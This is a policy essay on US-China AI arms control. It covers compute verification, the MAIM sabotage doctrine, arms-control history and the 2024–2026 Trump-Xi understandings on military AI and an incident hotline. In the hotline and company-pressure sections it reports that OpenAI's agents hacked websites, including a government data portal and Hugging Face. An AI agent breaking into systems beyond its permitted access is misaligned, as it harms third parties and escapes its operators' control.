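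Inspectors could visit declared data centres and install cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that they also compare each building with its plans to check for hidden rooms full of chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear plants. Such visits would miss undeclared sites.

IAEA inspectors already work in China, which *Local detours on a narrow path* considers a useful precedent. Its value is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection. American officials would worry most about data centres on Chinese military bases.

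Inside a declared site, inspectors would need to distinguish AI training from ordinary use, such as answering customers' questions. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let inspectors limit how fast chips exchange data, because large-scale training needs much more traffic between chips. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic.

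An inspector with full access to a site could steal its secrets, a problem that *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls the transparency-security trade-off. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests random audits as a way round it. The data centre keeps each input on site, and the inspectors receive only a hash of each output, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They then choose thousands of outputs a day to audit at random. If one output in 1,000 were illicit, 3,000 audits would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one illicit output. The audits would miss anything that ran on chips outside the recording system, so inspectors would still need to check the site's power use.

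A coarser limit would be easier to check. The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres they build. Satellites could find large sites from their heat, but they couldn't detect developers getting more out of the same power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in about two years at the slowest of these rates, or in less than seven months at the fastest. A cap on power alone would therefore lose its effect within a few years, and Barnett thinks a lasting agreement would also have to restrict some AI research.

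OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers share a measure of how well their models predict text after the first stage of training. This would capture efficiency gains that a limit on chips would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi objects that the measure leaves out everything a model learns later, and that scores from different companies are hard to compare.

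Governments can also limit how armies use AI instead of what they build. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. An army could also build a fully automatic system in peacetime without breaking such a limit, then switch it on when a war began.

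Such limits can still work when each side has its own reasons to want them. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. Each could see when the other broke the promise, and neither gave up any weapons. With AI, some of the evidence of compliance would have to come from records. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* how systems could keep tamper-evident logs of which model ran and what it did. Armies would be reluctant to show such logs to an enemy, but the logs could help establish afterwards whether an attack was an accident.

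Many of these tools are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that checks built into the hardware are feasible in principle but unevenly developed. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, likewise say that methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Their group includes Chinese, American and British researchers, which suggests some interest in the problem in both countries. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up work on verification, even though they aren't sure that slowing AI would be worthwhile. That seems sensible, because governments can't choose to use verification methods that don't exist yet.

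### Deterrence by sabotage

In most arms agreements, the main penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing again. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on a harsher threat. Schmidt, who led the NSCAI, and Wang, who took out the "AI War" advertisement, are known for urging the United States to compete, yet they and Hendrycks argue that neither superpower would let the other reach superintelligence first. The paper dismisses a voluntary pause because armies want the most dangerous abilities and nobody can yet verify that a rival has stopped.

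Hendrycks and colleagues expect each state to deter the other by threatening to sabotage any rush to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training or making its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the site. They think that hiding a giant data centre underground would cost too much and take years longer.

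This threat can work even if the game is played only once. Suppose sabotage has a probability s of destroying the project of a country that races alone, leaving it with nothing. Racing is then worth 5(1 − s), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if s is above 40 per cent. If superintelligence were worth 50 instead of 5, s would have to be above 94 per cent. A bigger prize therefore requires a more reliable threat, unless the attacker also threatens things the racer values more than its project.

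*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and had the means to sabotage them. Its historical examples include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. None of these targets could retaliate with a large nuclear arsenal, whereas China and the United States both could. The cyberattacks also did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

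Another weakness of covert attacks as a deterrent is that a victim that doesn't know about an attack won't learn to fear the next one. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault. But a nervous government might also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that better security could make sabotage by hackers or insiders impossible. That would leave only missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. AI is already helping defenders repair software flaws, so the country with the better models might become hard to sabotage while its rival was still exposed, and deterrence would no longer be mutual.

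Each side would also have to know which projects to attack, since a data centre that trains the next commercial model may look much like one that is training superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so their alternative to an unverifiable pause needs much of the same verification as a pause would. They cite as precedents the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights, but the United States left the first in 2002 and the second in 2020.

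MAIM is quite convincing as a description of what might happen, since a rival's approaching breakthrough already gives a government a reason to strike first. It is much weaker as a plan for keeping the peace, because it depends on two frightened governments reading each other correctly.

Economic threats carry less risk of war than military ones. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the United States should be ready to restrict trade to bring China into a mutual deal. China could do the same to the United States, because it has a near monopoly on some metals that chipmakers use.

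### Battleships, bomb tests and germs

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships. The treaty provided for no inspectors and hardly needed any, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch. Competition moved to cruisers, since the treaty limited their size but not their number, but the limits on battleships held for 14 years. They ended because Japan's leaders no longer accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's and gave formal notice that Japan was leaving. Japan then built the *Yamato*, nearly twice the treaty's size limit, behind screens. Foreign navies underestimated the ship, so even battleships were easier to count than to measure.

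In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left underground tests legal because they couldn't agree on how many inspections they needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The three countries kept to the ban, although France and China refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. But the ban did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and tested more than before.

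Detection of nuclear tests has since improved greatly. A worldwide network of sensors picked up all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. Yet a 1996 treaty to ban every nuclear test has never come into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Good verification makes an agreement possible, but governments must also be willing to commit to it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, although germ weapons are much easier to hide than battleships. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, partly in institutes that appeared to be civilian. In 1979 an anthrax leak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, 14 years after the convention came into force, when one of the programme's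 leading scientists defected. With the payoffs used above, restraint can survive a 14-year delay in detection only if each government values the following year at least 95% as much as the current one.

The United States gave up germ weapons in 1969 and didn't return to them, even though it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. It had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. A country can keep restraining itself when it suspects a rival of cheating if the banned weapon would add little to its own strength.

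Large data centres are hard to hide, as battleships were, but the software in a drone is difficult for a rival to check, much like the work of a germ laboratory. Agreements about AI are therefore most likely to last if they limit hardware, though competition will probably move to whatever they leave out.

### The case against counting on restraint

Anthropic, which wants the world to be able to slow down, has conceded much of the sceptics' argument about secret programmes. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes the company's June warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Anthropic added that anyone who continued while others paused could take the lead, and that earlier verification systems took decades to build.

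Barnett, who wants it to be possible to stop AI development, lists further difficulties. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips or keep inspectors out of military data centres. Developers might learn to train one model across many small sites. If a dangerous model already existed, its owner couldn't prove it had deleted every copy. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites.

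Cheating may also be hard to hide. Relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so Barnett thinks rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret project. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that whistleblower programmes have exposed wrongdoing in other sensitive industries. But a Chinese whistleblower would face much greater danger than an American one, so such programmes would probably expose more American cheating than Chinese.

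Unequal gains are a harder problem, because a freeze preserves the leader's advantage and better sensors don't change that. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls that the Soviet Union wasn't ready to discuss limits on its nuclear forces until it had caught up with the United States. He thinks China should want limits now, because being behind leaves it open to an American attack. Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, sees China's position as an obstacle to limits, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Beijing's hostile response to Amodei's call for a slowdown fits McGuire's view better.

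In the repeated game, restraint depends heavily on how much China values a freeze. If a freeze were worth 2 to China instead of 3, China would have to give the next period a weight of at least 0.75 for restraint to hold, even if the United States noticed cheating after one period. If the freeze were worth less than 1, China would rather race openly, however good the inspections were. Washington would then have to offer something that made restraint worth more to Beijing, such as better chips or room to catch up. Many American supporters of a slowdown would refuse to give China either.

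An agreement between the United States and China also wouldn't bind other countries. Barnett thinks the two could bring their allies into a deal today, but the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. The 1963 test ban survived French and Chinese testing because neither country was close to matching the superpowers. A deal on AI could tolerate outsiders for the same reason, until better methods let them build dangerous models with the chips they had.

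The sceptics' most practical objection concerns open models. A leading one takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can recall it once thousands of people have made copies. An agreement would have to stop a dangerous model before its release, which would hurt American businesses as well as Chinese developers. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for over a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. It also reports that China is moving to keep its most capable models closed, because its leaders fear the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. Each government may therefore restrain its own companies out of self-interest, even without a promise from the other.

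## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese leaders have discussed limits on AI several times since 2024, but they have signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Premise 4, that neither side can count on the other to hold back, has therefore never been rigorously tested. Still, each government has made some promises, and one can ask what it would lose by keeping them.

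| Announced | Understanding | Who announced it | What it limits | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | The launch decision | No agreed method |
| 26 September 2026 | Regular AI talks and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Nothing | By seeing whether the other side calls and answers |
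| 20 November 2026 | Humans take part in major military operations | Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary | How armies use AI | No agreed method |
| 20 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump | Undecided | Undecided |

### The nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House said the two leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary included the same point. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before.

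Neither government gave up much by making the promise. The United States had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 nuclear review, and the Chinese Communist Party, which insists on absolute command of its army, has little reason to let a computer start a nuclear war. Both countries will therefore probably keep the promise without inspectors. Similarly, the American decision to give up germ weapons held because the weapons had so little military use.

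But the statement covers only the final decision. Software may still interpret the radar signals, assess whether an attack is real and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide may have little else to go on. Petrov had time to doubt his computer in 1983, but an officer might find it harder to overrule a system that had always been right before. Asia Financial notes that the Pentagon expected China to hold much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030, and forces that are ready to fire sooner can leave less time to check a warning.

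The two governments also had no working forum for dealing with that problem. Their nuclear arms talks had stalled by the time of the Lima meeting, and their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva that May, apparently did not cover nuclear decisions.

### A hotline for accidents

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the visit led the two countries to approach AI issues more pragmatically. AsiaNews' *Trump and Xi in Beijing* (2026), however, reports that the presidents issued no joint statement and that competition over AI continued.

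On September 20, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and they agreed to set up a formal dialogue with an "incident line". In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent says he wants the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as AI agents that nobody can control and hackers who don't work for any government.

Trump seemed to want much less. On the morning of his summit with Xi four days later, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Xi then called at the White House for AI to remain under human control. On the 26th, both governments announced the AI dialogue and communication channel in nearly the same words, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's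 *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) show.

A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington would convince Beijing that a similar intrusion into Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

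Suppose Chinese engineers find American AI agents in a power company's network, and Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is a deliberate attack. It expects that Washington would call 80 per cent of the time after an accident, and 30 per cent of the time after an attack, to cover it up. If Washington calls, Beijing should lower its estimate to about 9 per cent. If nobody calls, it should raise it to about 47 per cent. A badly staffed hotline could therefore be worse than none, because Beijing would treat the lack of a call as evidence of an attack. A call would reassure Beijing more if it came with help that an attacker would be reluctant to give, such as the means to shut the agents down.

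China has left such calls unanswered before. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a hotline. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the usefulness of an AI hotline would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it. Neither government has defined an "incident". The two also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The memorandum may matter more than the AI hotline if an incident involves weapons.

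The channel doesn't stop anyone from deploying AI, and it could slightly encourage them to. In the stag-hunt version of the payoff table, racing alone is worth 2 and mutual restraint 3. If a hotline cut the expected loss from an accident from 3 to 1.5, racing alone would be worth 3.5, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. If both countries are racing anyway, a hotline still leaves them better off by reducing accidents, but making the race safer is a different aim from ending it.

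Bessent hoped that the November talks would also cover ways to test advanced models before their release. This could do more to change incentives, because countries give up less by pacing AI development if safety research advances faster. Trump was less keen on sharing, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above most estimates. Kyle Chan thinks this confidence makes Trump more willing to approve talks, though it evidently also makes him less willing to make concessions.

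### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC what they had agreed about military AI, which he called "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. The Straits Times quotes three versions from the interview:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
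- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are different promises. Taken literally, the first covers even a warship's automatic defences against missiles. The third would let software choose every target once a person had started the operation, so an army could keep it while routinely breaking the first.

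"Major" has no agreed meaning. A bombing campaign is surely major, but it is unclear whether a drone strike on one general or a cyberattack that cut off a city's power would be. "Involved" is equally vague. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A president who orders such a campaign is involved in all of it. A single officer working around the clock to approve every target would have about 86 seconds for each. Either arrangement would satisfy Bessent's wording without providing much human control.

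Xinhua's account is more general. In the version carried by Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence doesn't mention military operations. It also gives Xi's view of what the countries should do, whereas Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a planned action plan on strategic stability as agreed by both sides.

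In Washington in September, Xi had also said almost the same thing about human control, and neither government announced an agreement on military AI then. His remark in Shenzhen is therefore weak evidence that he accepted anything new. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

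Xi may have agreed in conversation but preferred not to publish a limit on his own army, though China did publish the nuclear promise in 2024. Bessent may also have turned a general remark into a specific one. The two governments' accounts differed on a smaller point in September, when the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" but Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence". Until Beijing confirms the military agreement, it is safest to treat it as an American official's account of a conversation.

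Even if Bessent's account is exact, neither side has explained how the agreement would be enforced, and a treasury secretary's interview does not bind American commanders. If Hegseth defined "major" in his revision of the directive on autonomous weapons, Chinese officials could at least read what the United States thought it had promised.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. The new dialogue would be a sensible place to work out such scenarios together. Each army would learn which of its own systems the other was most likely to mistake for an attack, without having to reveal its software.

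On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump announced a broader plan to set up "joint guardrails" with Xi because AI might be "too super". In September he had wanted no limits. Criticism at home over a run of technology outages also gave him a reason to announce something quickly. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. For now the announcement only states an intention, so companies can't adjust their plans to it.

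### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced AI chips remotely, including chips in data centres outside China. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was preparing to discuss AI risks with China at the time.

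Bessent said that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He had said almost exactly the same thing in Ireland in September.

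Bessent is right that a country can restrict chip sales and still require a human to approve an attack. But the two policies show where Washington relies on Chinese promises. It accepts an unwritten promise about military operations, where it gives up very little. On frontier models, where it thinks the outcome of the race is at stake, it instead limits what China can buy, which requires no promise. Washington therefore already assumes premise 4 in its policy on models.

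Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want joint management of risks while it keeps its technological advantage. Those terms give China little reason to accept a later deal limiting models. But Washington could make a deal more attractive by offering to relax some of its controls in return for limits that inspectors could check.

A trade dispute could easily interrupt the AI talks, which have barely begun. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rule, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In 2022 Beijing suspended climate talks and talks between military commanders after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

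### Agreements with other countries

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. They began informally in 2014. Since 2023, a group of government experts has been trying to write the elements of a possible agreement for the convention's 2026 review. The group works by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia can each block a result.

The United States and China also disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new rules. The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough. China says it favours a ban, but the definition in its 2022 paper covers only weapons that cannot be switched off once started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban using this definition would leave China free to build the autonomous drones that other countries worry about.

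In late 2025 more than 150 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia voted against it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty. In November 2026 he was still calling for a ban, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026). The talks have helped countries without such weapons agree on what they object to, but have not given Washington or Beijing any reason to delay deployment.

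US and Chinese support for joint statements has fallen over a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. Both countries endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed plan, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration on human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. The United States and China both declined to sign, although the declaration was not binding.

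The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at that summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. That describes a binding limit on weapons fairly well, but it explains less about the refusal to sign a text with no penalties, most of which the Pentagon's own directive already required. The Trump administration's dislike of international rules seems a better explanation. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

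Britain hopes to do better through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the group to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

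So far the compact is a proposal with no signatories. Its most useful part would be disclosure, since a government that regularly learned about foreign accidents would have less need to guess how careful its rivals were. But the G20 usually proceeds by consensus and has no inspectors, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen make a strict text unlikely. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Slow international talks could then delay rules that Britain could make on its own.

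### Pressure from inside the companies

More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Two months later, Amodei called for pacing, and the heads of two rival companies supported his call. Before the September summit, industry leaders also urged Trump to seek a safety framework with Xi.

The employees have some power, because few people can build the most capable models and companies compete hard to hire them. A company that expected a tenth of its researchers to leave over a reckless release would have a commercial reason to delay it. But signing a petition is a much weaker signal than resigning, and executives can't tell from the signatures how many people would leave.

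Amodei's call was stronger evidence, since the head of a leading company was asking for limits on his own products. But it didn't commit Anthropic to slowing down alone, and by late November the company had released Claude Fable 5.2. The release is consistent with his call, because he wanted the whole industry to slow down together. It also shows that a public call changes little while each company expects the others to carry on.

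In response to the companies, Bessent said the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He was discussing an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Any one company can slow down, and he has a good case for holding developers liable for what their agents do, but this doesn't help a company that would slow down only if its competitors did. Companies that agreed to release models more slowly could also be prosecuted under American antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's help even for a voluntary slowdown.

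Critics who call pacing naive about China have a stronger argument, which is that China could catch up. Suppose the American lead is six months. If American companies slowed down by a third and Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would be gone in 18 months. Trump made a political version of this argument in September, when he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. China would probably take longer than 18 months to catch up, because its developers seem to learn a good deal from American models and would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down. Even so, 18 months is enough time for useful safety work, but a slowdown could not continue for years unless China slowed down too.

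Self-interest is a poor explanation for a pacing petition with more than 1,000 signatures. A slowdown might protect Anthropic's position against newer firms, as David Sacks says, but it would do much less for an engineer at a company trying to catch up. Most employees with shares in an AI company would gain from faster growth.

Some of the people who once promoted the race now sound more like its critics. Alexandr Wang, who took out the "AI War" advertisement, is now Meta's chief AI officer. In an essay published on 22 November, he argued that people could hardly stay in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA quotes him as saying that researchers will have to act differently from the "default path". A binding commitment by Meta would do more to change what its competitors expect than this appeal to researchers in general.

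The Congress that takes office in January may push for both a pause in advanced AI development and stricter controls on chip exports. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared Wang's essay and called for the pause, along with a ban on superintelligence. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says other Democrats are signalling that they will press for the export controls. If both efforts succeeded, American companies would slow down and China would have even fewer chips. Amodei proposed something close to this in September, and Beijing rejected it.
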